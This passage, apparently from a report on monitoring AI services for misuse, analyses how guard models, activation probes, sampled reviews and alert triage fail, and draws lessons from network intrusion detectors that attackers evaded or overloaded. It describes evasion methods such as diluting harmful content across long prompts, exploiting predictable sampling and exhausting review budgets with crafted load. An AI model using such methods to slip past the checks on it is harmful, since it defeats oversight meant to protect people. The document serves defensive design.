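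Virus scanners face a similar problem, because email standards allow a sender to split one message over many emails. ClamAV can put the pieces back together before scanning, but this option is off by default, and the manual warns administrators never to use it on busy servers because an attacker could use it to overload them. The scanner has to store pieces while it waits for the rest, so checking the whole message can also use up capacity.

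A developer can combine the two approaches by checking the whole text first, then checking its segments only if the first verdict is "safe". Chen and colleagues did this in the tests above. Most traffic is harmless, however, so most long requests would go through both checks. The combination could still miss harm that is both diluted and spread out.

### Checking the answer or the model's activations

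A check on the answer can work even if no check found the harmful passage in a long prompt, because the answer must contain the harmful information to be useful to the attacker, however the request was phrased or padded. The system can also check the answer as the model writes it, instead of waiting for a long text and then truncating it. Google Cloud, for example, applies no token limit when Model Armor screens text in real time.

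Dilution can still affect a check that reads only the output, because answers can be long too. In tests by Chen and colleagues, guard models lost at least as much accuracy on answers as on prompts when the harmful share of the text shrank. The check also flags an answer only after the provider has used the computation to produce it. And if somebody plants instructions in a document to misdirect an AI agent, the agent's resulting actions may look ordinary in the output alone.

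The remaining option is to read the activations that the model computes anyway, as linear probes do. The model has to process the whole request to answer it, so this kind of check can cover all of it with very little extra computation. But full coverage doesn't prevent dilution. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested one such check, kNNGuard, on two small language models. kNNGuard compares the activations at the end of a prompt with those from 100 stored examples, half of them acceptable and half not. It ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 74% of the time on short prompts, but only 55% of the time on long ones, which is barely better than chance.

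The problem arose partly because activations change with the length of a text and all the stored examples were short, and partly because a single reading at the end had to represent the whole prompt. Ronchetti added longer examples and took readings at regular intervals while the model processed the prompt, which raised the figure for long prompts to 83% without running the model again. The probe in Anthropic's production system already scores every token, so this kind of dilution should affect it less.

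The same study shows how a test can fail to reveal the weakness a cap creates. The full version of kNNGuard also uses a small separate program that reads only the first 256 tokens. This program still did well on the long harmful prompts because their harmful content ran all the way through. Attackers have no reason to write prompts that way, so developers who test a capped check only on ordinary long texts may wrongly conclude that the cap does no harm.

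Ronchetti had less success when the check had to decide whether a source passage supports an answer, a task that requires comparing distant parts of a text. With longer stored examples, kNNGuard's activation readings ranked the pairs correctly about 85% of the time for medium-length passages, but 61% for long ones. The separate program stayed close to chance even when Ronchetti removed its cap or had it process the text in segments.

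## How much protection comes from checking only some requests?

Sampling lets the developer check some requests thoroughly but leaves most unread, whereas a cap leaves part of a long request unread. How much protection sampling gives depends on how often a violator has to break the rules, what happens to violators who get caught, and whether violators can predict which requests the system will check.

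### The chance of catching at least one violation

Suppose that a system has a sampling rate of p and that a check catches a violation with probability d. The system then catches any one violation with probability pd and misses it with probability 1 − pd. If the outcomes are independent, it misses all of n violations with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

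The table shows this chance for a check that catches 80% of the violations it examines.

| Number of violations | Sampling rate 1% | Sampling rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 10 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 55% | 99.98% |
| 500 | 98% | over 99.99% |

Sampling therefore works well against sustained misuse. Anthropic, for example, found a customer with more than 100,000 serious violations through its self-assessment system. A check that detects 80% of the violations it examines would almost certainly have caught at least one of them, even if it had sampled only one request in 10,000.

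Sampling works badly against a single grave event. Someone who needs only one detailed answer about a dangerous pathogen has a 99.2% chance of going undetected when 1% of requests are checked. Even a perfect classifier would raise the chance of a catch only from 0.8% to 1%, because the chance of catching a single violation can't exceed the sampling rate.

If a developer checks a random 1% of requests and the check detects 80% of the violations it examines, an average of 124 violations go through before the developer catches one. That may be acceptable for spam or minor fraud, where each violation does little harm and the developer can close the account afterwards.

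Besides saving computation, sampling reduces false alarms in the same proportion as it reduces catches. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, checking a million of them produces about 1,000 false alarms, and checking a 1% sample produces about 10.

### When violations are not independent

The formula overstates detection if a check tends to miss the same violators every time. Suppose the check reaches its 80% detection rate by always recognising violations by 80% of violators and never recognising those by the other 20%, perhaps because they write in a language it handles badly. After 500 violations each, checking 1% of requests will have caught about 79% of violators instead of 98%, and further violations will hardly raise that figure.

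It also matters whether the developer samples requests or accounts. If the developer picks 1% of accounts and reads everything they send, a violator in the other 99% escapes review however many violations they commit. Drawing a new sample every day would fix this over time. A given account would have about a 63% chance of being picked at least once in 100 days.

Selection also has to be unpredictable. Checking every hundredth request covers 1% of requests, but someone who works out the pattern can avoid the checks.

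Spreading violations over many accounts doesn't change the chance that the system catches at least one, but it makes each catch less useful. Suppose one person commits 500 violations through 100 accounts, five on each. If the developer checks 1% of requests and detects 80% of the violations among them, it will catch about four of the accounts. Unless something links those accounts to the others, about 96 will remain open.

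### The inspection game

So far, the number of violations has been fixed in advance, but people may commit fewer if they expect to get caught. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party follows the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as soon as possible. Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution.

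In a simple version for an AI service, the developer decides whether to check a request, and the user decides whether to break the rules. A check lowers the developer's payoff by c, and a missed violation lowers it by L. The user gains b from a missed violation but gets a penalty F instead if caught. The table gives the developer's average payoff first and the user's second.

| | User complies | User violates |
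|---|---|---|
| Developer checks | −c, 0 | −c − (1 − d)L, (1 − d)b − dF |
| Developer doesn't check | 0, 0 | −L, b |

Suppose that checking is worthwhile when the user commits a violation, and that the user would comply if a check were certain. The only stable outcome is then for the developer to randomise whether to check and for the user to randomise whether to violate. If the developer always checks, the user complies and the checks are wasted. If the developer therefore stops checking, the user starts committing violations, which makes checking worthwhile again.

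The sampling rate that deters violations follows from the user's payoffs. At a sampling rate of p, a violation brings the user an average of

(1 − pd)b − pdF

Compliance brings zero, so violating doesn't pay when this is zero or less. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition

p ≥ b / (d(b + F))

If the penalty is nine times the gain and the check catches 80% of violations, the developer has to check at least 12.5% of requests. If the penalty is 99 times the gain, 1.25% is enough. A heavier penalty therefore reduces the checking needed, but it also falls on innocent users whom the classifier flags by mistake, so a developer who relies on it needs a way to correct errors before imposing it.

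The condition assumes that a violator who is caught loses the gain. This is true if the check blocks the answer, but not if the developer samples stored logs after the user has read it. The violator then keeps b whether or not they are caught, and the condition becomes p ≥ b / (dF). The difference is small when the penalty is much larger than the gain. When the two are equal and detection is 80%, a check that blocks the answer has to cover 62.5% of requests, while checking every log still isn't enough.

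For deterrence to work, users also have to know about the checks. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. For an AI developer, this would mean publishing the sampling rate while keeping secret which requests are checked.

### When accounts are cheap to replace

Closing an account is a severe penalty for a business that has built its product on one company's model, but for someone who can open another account in minutes, the penalty F is little more than the price of the new account.

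Suppose a violation is worth $100 to the user and a new account costs $5. At 80% detection, the deterrence condition gives a minimum sampling rate of 100 / (0.8 × 105), or 119%, so even checking every request wouldn't deter the user. The penalty would have to be at least a quarter of the gain for full checking to work as a deterrent. At 1% sampling, each account would last an average of 125 violations, including the one that got it closed, so replacing accounts would cost about four cents per violation.

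A very large gain causes the same problem. As the gain b grows, the required sampling rate approaches 1/d, which is at least 100%. Someone intent on mass murder may value a single answer so highly that no penalty available to an AI company would deter them. To stop such a person, the developer needs a check that blocks the answer.

Sampling can still be useful when it doesn't deter misuse. With each catch, the developer learns a method of misuse, interrupts the account and gains evidence that may link it to other accounts. Developers can also raise F by verifying customers' identities, so that a banned customer can't easily return under another name.

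### A fixed number of inspections

A developer with a fixed number of reviewer hours has to ration them over time. Arms-control researchers studied this problem early on. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a memorandum for the US research organisation RAND Corporation, considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a treaty limiting military production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests.

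*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a small case with two periods and one inspection. The inspectee can violate once and sees whether the inspector has already used the inspection. The inspector gains 1 for catching a violation, loses 1 for missing one, and gets 0 if no violation occurs.

The inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. If the inspectee violates at once, the inspector catches the violation a third of the time and misses it two thirds of the time, for an average payoff of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If the inspectee waits, a third of the time the inspector has already used the inspection, so the inspectee violates safely and the inspector's payoff is −1. The rest of the time the inspection is still available, so the inspectee complies and the payoff is 0. The average is again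 −1/3, so the inspectee gains nothing by choosing one period over the other.

An even split between the periods would be worse for the inspector, because an unused inspection deters the inspectee. If the inspector used it in the first period half the time, an inspectee who waited would gain 1/2 on average.

For n periods, m inspections and one intended violation, the inspector's average result with these payoffs is

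−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Over ten periods, this gives an average loss of 0.82 with one inspection, 0.48 with three and 0.20 with five. An inspector with none would lose 1. Inspecting half the periods therefore removes about 80% of the loss, partly because some violations never happen.

Von Stengel extended the model to inspectees who may violate several times, with a different reward each time. Under the model's assumptions about penalties, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or has already committed. This helps an inspector who doesn't know what happened in uninspected periods, just as a developer doesn't know what happened in unsampled requests. If the inspector can also commit to the schedule in advance, the inspectee complies as long as any inspections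 remain.

Two features of the model fit AI services poorly. First, the game ends when the inspector catches a violation. Von Stengel justifies this partly by noting that a known violator may face much closer surveillance, but a violator who opens a new account would not. Second, the inspectee in the model can count the inspections, whereas a user usually can't tell whether a developer has sampled a request.

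The second difference favours the developer. In the two-period case, if the inspectee couldn't see whether the inspector had already used the inspection, the inspector could pick either period with equal probability. Any violation would then have a 50% chance of being caught, and the inspector's average result would rise from −1/3 to zero. Developers with a daily quota of reviews therefore have good reason to hide how much of it is left.

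### What sampling lost in network traffic

Operators of large networks have long sampled traffic because their equipment can't record all of it. Internet traffic travels in small units called packets, and a flow is a group of packets from the same connection. *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (Mai, Chuah and colleagues, 2006) tested how well attack detectors worked on sampled traffic from a major internet provider.

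One test used 17 hours of network traffic in which a detector with access to all the data had found 21 sudden surges. Such surges can come from attacks that try to overwhelm a service or from ordinary crowds of visitors. The researchers compared sampling individual packets with sampling whole flows, using rates that gave each sample the same number of flows.

| Packet sampling rate | Share of flows in either sample | Surges found by packet sampling | Surges found by flow sampling |
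|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36.7% | 19 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.0% | 6 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1 of 21 | 13 of 21 |

Most of the surges consisted of many small flows. Packet sampling tends to pick up large flows because they contain more packets, while flow sampling gives every flow the same chance of being selected. Two other methods, designed to measure the largest flows accurately, did even worse than packet sampling at 1 in 100: one found a single surge and the other found two. Operators had good reasons to use such methods for planning capacity, but the methods discarded data needed to detect attacks.

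Random sampling also adds noise. At the lowest rate, nearly 80% of the variation in the sampled flow counts came from the sampling itself, which made real surges harder to distinguish from random variation.

Mai and colleagues then tested detectors for port scans, in which a computer tries many addresses or entry points, often to find weak machines. One detector found 79.6% of the known scanners with all the data and 45.6% with one packet in 500. At one packet in 10, it still found about 81%, but its false positives tripled. The detector treated a connection with only one opening packet as a failed attempt, a typical sign of scanning, so it mistook longer, harmless connections for failed attempts when the sample included only their first packet. Sampling whole flows avoided this problem and reduced detection by only about 15% at the lowest rate.

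Sampling whole flows takes more computing power because the equipment has to assign every packet to a flow before choosing which flows to keep. The comparison held the number of flows equal, not the computing power, so it somewhat favors flow sampling. The researchers also kept this port-scan detector's original settings, which were meant for complete data, so an adjusted version might have done better. They did adjust a second detector to each sampling rate, but it too found fewer scanners as the samples got smaller.

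The results suggest that developers should sample whole conversations instead of single messages, because a message can look harmful alone but be harmless in context, or the reverse. The drawback, as with sampling accounts, is that if a violator commits 50 violations in one conversation, a 1% sample of conversations has at most a 1% chance of including any of them. A developer could combine the two methods by sampling single messages and reading the whole conversation whenever a sampled message looks suspicious.

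Later processing can also lose information. *Influence of Data-Reduction Techniques on Traffic Anomaly Detection* examined a week of traffic from the Abilene and Geant research networks and considered three common ways of reducing data: sampling, combining measurements over time, and removing details of addresses. It describes anomaly detection as extremely sensitive to such choices.

### Dividing reviews among alerts

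Many systems run a lightweight check on everything and have people review only some of the alerts. Reviewing the most serious alerts first works well if attackers don't adapt to it, but an attacker who knows the order can choose an attack that triggers only low-priority alerts.

Suppose a system produces 100 alerts of type A and 100 of type B each day, and reviewers can read only 100 of them. A missed attack does 10 units of damage if it triggers a type A alert and 8 if it triggers a type B alert. The attacker knows the review policy and chooses the attack with the higher expected damage.

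| Policy | Type A alerts read | Type B alerts read | Attacker's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 100 | 0 | B | 8 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | A | 5 |
| Balanced split | 56 | 44 | B, by a small margin | 4.5 |

The balanced split makes both attacks about equally attractive, so the attacker gains almost nothing by switching. Strict priority can do better than an even split. If a missed type B attack caused a loss of only 4, the loss would be 4 under strict priority, still 5 under an even split, and about 2.9 under a balanced split.

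#### Hospital records

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to hospital staff who look at patients' records without a good reason. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States recorded about 1.8 million accesses to its records each workday. More than 30,000 of them triggered alerts, and its privacy officials could investigate only a small fraction of these.

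In the researchers' model, the auditor commits to a policy, and potential violators observe it before deciding whether to open a record and which one. The policy sets a maximum budget for each type of alert and investigates the types in a random order. The maximum prevents a common type of alert from using up the whole budget, and the random order prevents violators from knowing which type will come last.

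The main test used 28 workdays of access logs. It covered seven types of alert, for example when an employee opened the record of a neighbour or of somebody with the same surname. The researchers compared their policy with three simpler ones:

- a random order, with the budgets per type that their own method had chosen
- random budgets per type, with the best order for those budgets
- a strict order that started with the most damaging type

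Their policy had the lowest losses. The strict order tended to do very poorly because violators could predict it. Once the auditor could investigate 90 alerts a day, less than a quarter of the average number in the test, the calculated loss fell to zero. At that point, every potential violator in the model preferred to comply. The results were similar for a public set of 1,000 credit applications with five types of alert.

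These losses are calculated from the model, not measured from real violations before and after a policy change. Yan and colleagues chose the gains and penalties themselves, and drew the potential violators and victims from a small random sample. The ranking of the policies is therefore more informative than the figure of 90 alerts.

#### Network attacks and card fraud

Hospital auditors may have a day to plan, but a network attacker can watch which alerts remain open and adapt. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models this as a game over many periods. The attacker sees all open alerts and knows which ones the defender has investigated. The attacker also knows the defender's policy but can't predict the random choices it makes.

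There are too many possible policies to compare directly, so the researchers built up a small collection for each side. In each round, they calculated each side's best random mixture of the policies collected so far. They then trained one neural network to find the attacker's best reply to the defender's mixture, and another to find the defender's best reply to the attacker's. They added both replies to the collections and repeated this until neither side could improve much, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

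The network-attack experiment ran Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector, on CICIDS2017, a public set of recorded traffic. The traffic came from only ten ordinary desktop computers, so the average number of false alerts was multiplied by 100 to imitate a larger network. This gave about 92,000 false alerts every half hour. In the main comparison, the defender could investigate 1,000 of them, or about 1%.

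The learned policy did about 50% better than an even split among alert types, and the even split did much better than Suricata's own priorities. The priorities did worse because, in the study's data, the two alert types left at the highest priority produced about 48,000 false alerts per period, and a defender who strictly followed the priorities would have spent the whole budget on them. That defender would never have investigated the alerts from four of the seven attacks, which triggered neither type.

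Fixed priorities also ignore how many alerts an attack produces. In the data, the "infiltration" attack triggered 862 alerts of one medium-priority type, compared with an average of 1,600 false alerts of that type. Investigating ten of these alerts at random would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one from the attack. A web attack triggered only six alerts of the same type, so ten investigations would have had less than a 4% chance of including one. A policy that accounts for these numbers can use a few investigations to catch attacks that trigger many alerts, and the rest to look for attacks that trigger few.

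The second test used 284,807 card transactions, fewer than 500 of them fraudulent. Each period produced about 96 false alerts, and the defender could investigate only 10 to 30 alerts in total. The learned policy usually did at least 25% better than the alternatives, which included Yan and colleagues' method for hospital records. That method sometimes did worse than an even split because it planned for one period at a time.

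The hospital method did better, however, against a less careful attacker that simply chose the most damaging fraud it had the resources for, beating the learned policy by 8% with a small budget and 13% with a large one. With the large budget, an attacker who planned carefully could make the hospital method do almost 18% worse, while the learned policy still performed well. Preparing for the most capable attacker therefore sacrifices some protection if most attackers are careless.

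An AI developer could apply the main lesson without training such a policy. In the earlier example with 1,000 flagged exchanges and 400 reviews a day, reviewers could read the 350 with the highest scores and a random 50 of the other 650. Each lower-scoring exchange would then have about an 8% chance of review instead of none. The developer could also use the random reviews to estimate how many harmful exchanges receive low scores.

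#### Warning users before an audit

An audit can deter people more effectively if they are warned at the right moment. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a system that sometimes warns hospital employees that it may investigate an access. The employee can then continue or give up, and audits take place at the end of the day.

The researchers tested this on 56 workdays of records, with about 10.75 million accesses. An average day produced about 461 alerts of the types they studied. Compared with a similar policy without warnings, the auditor's expected result improved by 16% with a budget of 30 audits a day, 47% with 50 and 77% with 70. These figures assume that a warning that drives away an honest employee does little harm. When the researchers assumed more harm and kept back more of the budget for repeated attempts, the improvement at 30 audits was only 3%.

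Warnings deterred honest employees at the hospital, who gave up 18.6% of the time when they saw one. An AI service that warned users too freely could likewise lose legitimate customers.

The researchers based the study's payoffs on an expert's advice, so the study also provides realistic numbers for the deterrence condition. A violator who got caught lost about four to eight times as much as a successful one gained. If an audit always identifies a violation, the condition requires the hospital to audit 12% to 19% of alerts, depending on the type, or about 72 alerts on an average day. If the penalties were a tenth as large, the hospital would have to audit 57% to 71%, or about 299 alerts a day.

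With a daily budget, a violator could wait until close to midnight, when the system predicts few further alerts and may have little budget left. To address this, Yan and colleagues made the system switch to an earlier, higher estimate of future alerts near the end of the day. The system then uses up the remaining budget more slowly, so waiting brings no obvious advantage.

### How realistic the assumptions about attackers are

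In these models, attackers know the policy and choose the best response to it. Real attackers usually know less. Tong and colleagues argue that this is a safe assumption because, in their model, a less informed attacker can only do less damage. They also tested what happened when the defender misjudged how many attacks the attacker could mount. Results were about 5% worse for network attacks and less than 10% worse for card fraud, so the policy doesn't depend on an exact estimate.

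The same argument doesn't apply to deterrence. A person who doesn't know about the audits, or doesn't weigh the risks rationally, may break the rules even when the model predicts compliance. Both hospital studies list the assumption of full rationality as a limitation. Developers shouldn't assume that violations have stopped just because the deterrence condition holds in the model.

Tong's model and the 2018 hospital model also assume a zero-sum game, in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. This is often wrong for AI misuse. A fraudster might earn a few hundred dollars from an answer that causes far greater losses to other people. A developer who ranked violations only by their value to the user would review too few of the most harmful ones. The warning study avoids this by giving the auditor and the attacker separate payoffs.

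A bigger difficulty is that the 2018 hospital model assumes the auditor knows who all the potential violators are. The warning system relies on this even more heavily, since in some conditions its best policy is to audit only accesses that triggered a warning. A violator could then keep trying until no warning appeared. The researchers reply that giving up after a warning effectively reveals the violator's identity, and they reserve 1% or 5% of the budget to investigate repeated attempts. Unlike hospital employees, users of an AI service may be able to return under a new identity.

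Finally, the hospital models assume that violators add very few alerts to those that honest employees trigger. Yan and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that anyone in a hospital would deliberately manipulate the number of alerts, because a few undetected violations would not be worth the trouble. Tong's model lets attacks add alerts, but an attack fails if the defender investigates any of them. Neither model covers an attacker who triggers alerts only to use up the review budget and accepts that reviewers will investigate many of them.

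## What happened when network intrusion detectors were overloaded?

Network security engineers faced attackers who use up checking capacity long before AI developers did. A network intrusion detector examines the traffic on an organisation's network and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Many detectors rely on signatures, which are stored patterns from known attacks, such as a string of characters that appears in attempts to break into a web server.

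The data in a connection may be spread over many packets, which can arrive out of order, so the detector can't just read packets one at a time. It has to store the pieces, put them in order and search the result, and it has to do this for every connection on the network at once.

### Why a passive detector fails open

The standard detectors of the 1990s passively received a copy of each packet while the original travelled straight to its destination. An organisation could therefore install one without slowing its network, and a broken detector did not disconnect anyone. But if a detector fell behind, packets still reached their destinations unchecked.

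Ptacek and Newsham (1998) provided the founding analysis of this weakness in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*. They compared passive detectors with firewalls, which stand in the path of the traffic. A good firewall fails closed, so the network becomes unreachable if it crashes. A passive detector can only fail open because it has no control over the traffic. Anyone who overloads it can attack the network as if the detector weren't there.

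When a computer misses a packet in a connection, the other side sends it again, but a passive detector has no practical way to request another copy. If the detector misses enough packets, it can lose track of the whole connection.

Ptacek and Newsham identified four main resources that could run out.

| Resource | What the detector uses it for | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Decoding packets and matching them to connections | Packets wait in a buffer, and the system drops new ones once the buffer is full |
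| Memory | Keeping records of open connections and incomplete data | The detector stops or becomes extremely slow |
| Disk space | Storing logs of events | The detector can't record later events |
| Network capacity | Copying packets from the network | The network interface drops packets before the detector can read them |

Memory is especially hard to manage because the detector must eventually discard old records. It runs out of memory if it discards them too slowly, and it loses information about active connections if it discards them too quickly.

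The detector is also likely to run short of resources before the computers it protects do, because it has to process all of their traffic and work out how each one will interpret it. According to Ptacek and Newsham, detectors could keep up only because networks rarely ran at full capacity.

### What the 1998 tests measured

Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products: RealSecure from Internet Security Systems, NetRanger from WheelGroup, SessionWall-3 from AbirNet, and a monitoring engine from Network Flight Recorder that customers could use to build a detector. Each of their 27 tests delivered the same well-known web attack in a different way. A separate computer received the same packets, which showed whether the attack would have reached a real target intact.

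All four products failed seriously. For example, none recognised the attack when its packets arrived in fragments, which also occur in ordinary traffic. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade every product, and that nobody should fully trust network detectors until their makers had fundamentally redesigned them. They called for independent testing and advised buyers to demand the source code.

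However, these tests measured whether the detectors reconstructed traffic correctly, not how they coped with overload, which was measured later. Three of the products ran on an otherwise idle network. The researchers had only limited access to the fourth, NetRanger, and could not run seven of the 27 tests on it. In their abstract, they describe every product as vulnerable to all three kinds of attack in the title, but they base the denial-of-service claim on an analysis of how detectors work.

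They also advised operators not to respond automatically to attacks that are easy to forge. Some products could block the apparent source of an attack, but a sender can put a false address on a packet, so a forged attack could cause the detector to cut off legitimate users or an essential service. The researchers suggested keeping a list of addresses that the system would never block, a feature that none of the four products appeared to offer.

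Detectors soon became better at reconstructing traffic. Version 1.8 of Snort, a free detector written by Martin Roesch, added modules for tracking connections and reassembling their data (Roesch, 2001, *Snort 1.8 released*). In an earlier message, Roesch expected the new code to reassemble several thousand connections at once and track more than 64,000 (reproduced in Mayers, 2001, *RE: Stream4 and other stuff*). The code was meant for users who needed to reassemble more than 256 connections at once.

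The new code still had limited memory for its records, 8 MB by default, and removed inactive connections more aggressively once it exceeded that amount. This kept the detector running but could discard a slow connection that still mattered.

Ptacek and Newsham also suggested that a detector unable to interpret a strange sequence of packets could at least warn the administrator, but this worked less well. Vern Paxson, who developed a detector called Bro, had looked for one such irregularity for years and found that it was almost always harmless, usually the result of faulty software. Roesch (2002) explained that Snort could raise similar warnings but left them off by default because users complained about the noise.

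Some newer systems, called intrusion prevention systems, sit in the path of the traffic, as firewalls do. An overloaded one may drop packets instead of letting them through unchecked, which slows or breaks the network rather than leaving a gap in coverage.

### When one packet costs far more than another

An attacker can overload a detector by sending more traffic than it can process, but this takes a lot of bandwidth. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that a little traffic could be enough if each packet required unusually heavy processing. They used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem to overload a computer dedicated to running Bro. After six minutes, Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic.

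The weakness was in Bro's hash tables. A hash table uses a formula to decide where to store each record. It can normally find any record almost at once, but it slows down badly if too many records end up in the same place. Crosby and Wallach's remedy was universal hashing, which picks the formula at random so that a sender can't predict where records will go. It performed about as well as ordinary methods and was provably secure against this kind of attack.

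*Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) reports a much larger difference in Snort, a network intrusion detection system (NIDS). Snort took an average of 20.6 seconds to inspect a gigabyte of recorded traffic from a university. The slowest packets to inspect in the study took about 31 million seconds (almost a year) per gigabyte, 1.5 million times the average.

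The cause was repeated work. Many Snort rules consist of several steps, and when a later step failed, the program went back and tried other ways to satisfy the earlier ones. It kept no record of what had already failed, so it could repeat the same failed comparison many times. For a packet of n bytes and a rule with k steps that could trigger this repetition, the work could grow in proportion to nᵏ. With four such steps, doubling the packet's size would multiply the worst-case work by 16.

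Smith and colleagues fixed this with memoization, which means storing results to avoid computing them again. The revised program records the positions in the packet where it has tried each step and skips any repeat. Skipping repeats never changes the verdict, because a step that leads to failure from one position will always lead to failure from that position. The worst-case work becomes proportional to the number of steps times n², so doubling the packet's size only quadruples that work.

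The researchers measured the slowdown for seven rules. The table compares the most expensive packets for each rule with average traffic.

| Version of Snort | Rule with the smallest slowdown | Rule with the largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 884 times | 1.5 million times |
| With memoization | 35 times | 2,775 times |
| With memoization and further optimisations | 4.3 times | 8.5 times |

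The optimisations remove more of the unnecessary comparisons, again without changing any verdict. In the experiments, memoization increased Snort's memory use by less than 0.1%.

In a live test, the researchers sent 300 intrusions through a small network over five minutes, along with 10 megabits per second of ordinary traffic. Snort detected all 300 when nobody tried to slow it down. When the researchers also sent packets that took a long time to inspect, it detected none, although these packets used at most 4 kilobits per second, or 1/2,500 of the ordinary traffic. With the fix, Snort again detected all 300. Its developers confirmed the problem and adopted the fix.

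The only signs of trouble in the original version were heavy processor use and an occasional warning that looked unrelated. An administrator who looked only at its alerts might have concluded that little was happening on the network.

The test computer was ordinary for its time, but faster hardware would not have solved the problem. A computer ten times as fast would still have taken 1.5 million times as long over the worst packets as over average ones. Deleting the vulnerable rules would not have been a good solution either, because about 8% of more than 3,800 rules were affected to some degree, and each was meant to detect a real form of misuse.

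Other researchers had proposed time-outs for slow inspections. Smith and colleagues accepted that time-outs could guarantee a minimum speed, but said they would leave periodic gaps in detection. They preferred to fix the algorithm because this kept both speed and coverage. They also warned that there were probably other inputs that took very long to inspect. In preliminary work on a different weakness, they had slowed Snort by a factor of up to 1,000.

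### Why average cost is a poor guide to capacity

If ordinary traffic uses half of a detector's capacity, an attacker has to add as much work as that traffic creates to overload the detector. If the attacker's traffic takes r times as much work per byte as ordinary traffic, the attacker has to send 1/r of the ordinary volume.

When the rule's worst-case ratio r is 1.5 million, the attacker needs to add less than one byte for every million bytes of ordinary traffic. After the fix, the same rule has a worst-case ratio of about 6, so the attacker needs to add about 16% to the ordinary volume. This is still possible, but the operator is much more likely to notice it.

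These two detectors would have nearly the same average processing time on an ordinary day, because ordinary traffic almost never contains the packets that are slow to process. An operator who planned capacity from that average could double the hardware and remain almost as exposed as before. The worst-case processing time per item is therefore a more useful measure for a system that attackers may try to overload.

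Developers can't always find an algorithm that needs little work in the worst case. *SurgeProtector* (Atre, Sadok and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the order in which a system processes packets. Its scheduler gives priority to packets that need little work for their size, so a small packet that needs a lot of work has to wait. This puts a constant limit on how much innocent traffic each unit of attack traffic can displace, which traditional schedulers don't do. In simulated attacks, an open-source detector lost 90% to 99% less innocent traffic with the new scheduler than without it.

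This method lets the detector keep checking ordinary traffic, but the packets that take the most processing still have to wait, and some may never get a full inspection. If the detector is passive, those packets reach their destination anyway. A developer who uses this method therefore needs a separate rule for items at the back of the queue.

### Limiting the damage when memory runs out

Processing time becomes available again as soon as a task ends, but a detector may have to hold incomplete data in memory until the missing pieces arrive. Dharmapurikar and Paxson (2005), in *Robust TCP Stream Reassembly in the Presence of Adversaries*, designed hardware for reassembling connections on the assumption that somebody would try to fill this memory. (TCP is the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data complete and in order.)

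The researchers first measured how often packets arrived out of order in ordinary traffic, so that they could design a system that handled normal use efficiently. They then changed the design to withstand deliberate misuse. They concluded that no design could prevent all the damage, but that allocating resources carefully could greatly reduce it.

They expressed the remaining risk in "zombie equations", named after the common term for computers that an attacker has taken over. For a given design, each equation gives the number of compromised machines an attacker would need to harm legitimate connections beyond an acceptable level.

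As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a detector has 100 MB of spare memory and lets each source address use at most 50 KB. An attacker would need about 2,000 machines to fill it. Without the per-source limit, one machine might be enough. Cutting the limit to 25 KB would double the number of machines needed, but would also interrupt more legitimate users with poor connections.

This is more informative than calling a system secure or insecure, because an operator can compare 2,000 machines with the number that likely attackers control, then decide whether to buy more memory or tighten the limit.

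### False alarms sent on purpose

Around 2001, several groups found that they could also flood a detector with false alarms. Snort's signatures were public, so anyone could find out what would trigger an alert. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) gave the first academic account of the problem in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*. In experiments with an early version of Snort, they could trigger almost all of its signatures, producing several hundred kinds of alarm.

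The researchers kept their own software private but knew of at least three similar projects, one of which could trigger 450 alarms within two seconds. A flood that size might disable the detector by exhausting its processor or filling its disk. Even if the detector kept working, a real attack could go unnoticed among the false alarms, and the detector's logs would lose much of their value as evidence. Patton and colleagues argued that signature-based detectors were limited mainly by their inability to suppress false alarms, rather than by their ability to recognise attacks.

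The creators of one of these programs gave it only to companies that made detectors, according to a commentator writing as security curmudgeon (2001) on a security news mailing list. A press report in the same post described two fixes from Internet Security Systems, the maker of RealSecure, and noted that the attacker's bandwidth limited the size of the flood.

Roesch guessed that these fixes stopped the flood from disabling RealSecure, a competitor's product, without enabling it to distinguish real connections from forged ones. In a reply on the Snort mailing list, Roesch (2001) added that a company with secret code could simply filter out the telltale features of one flooding program. Snort's code was public, so attackers could read any such filter and avoid it. Snort needed a remedy that would work even if attackers knew exactly how it operated.

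The remedy was a new Snort option to ignore TCP packets that didn't belong to an established connection, so that they wouldn't cause false alarms. Before two computers exchange data over TCP, they complete a handshake, in which one asks to connect, the other replies and the first confirms. Someone who sends packets from a false address normally can't complete the handshake, because the reply goes to that address.

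This also removes the work of checking those packets against the affected rules. Cisco's *State-Related TCP Exploits*, part of the current manual for its security products, still recommends the method so that analysts can concentrate on meaningful alerts. Cisco advises against recording every packet outside an established connection, because the records would quickly overload the system.

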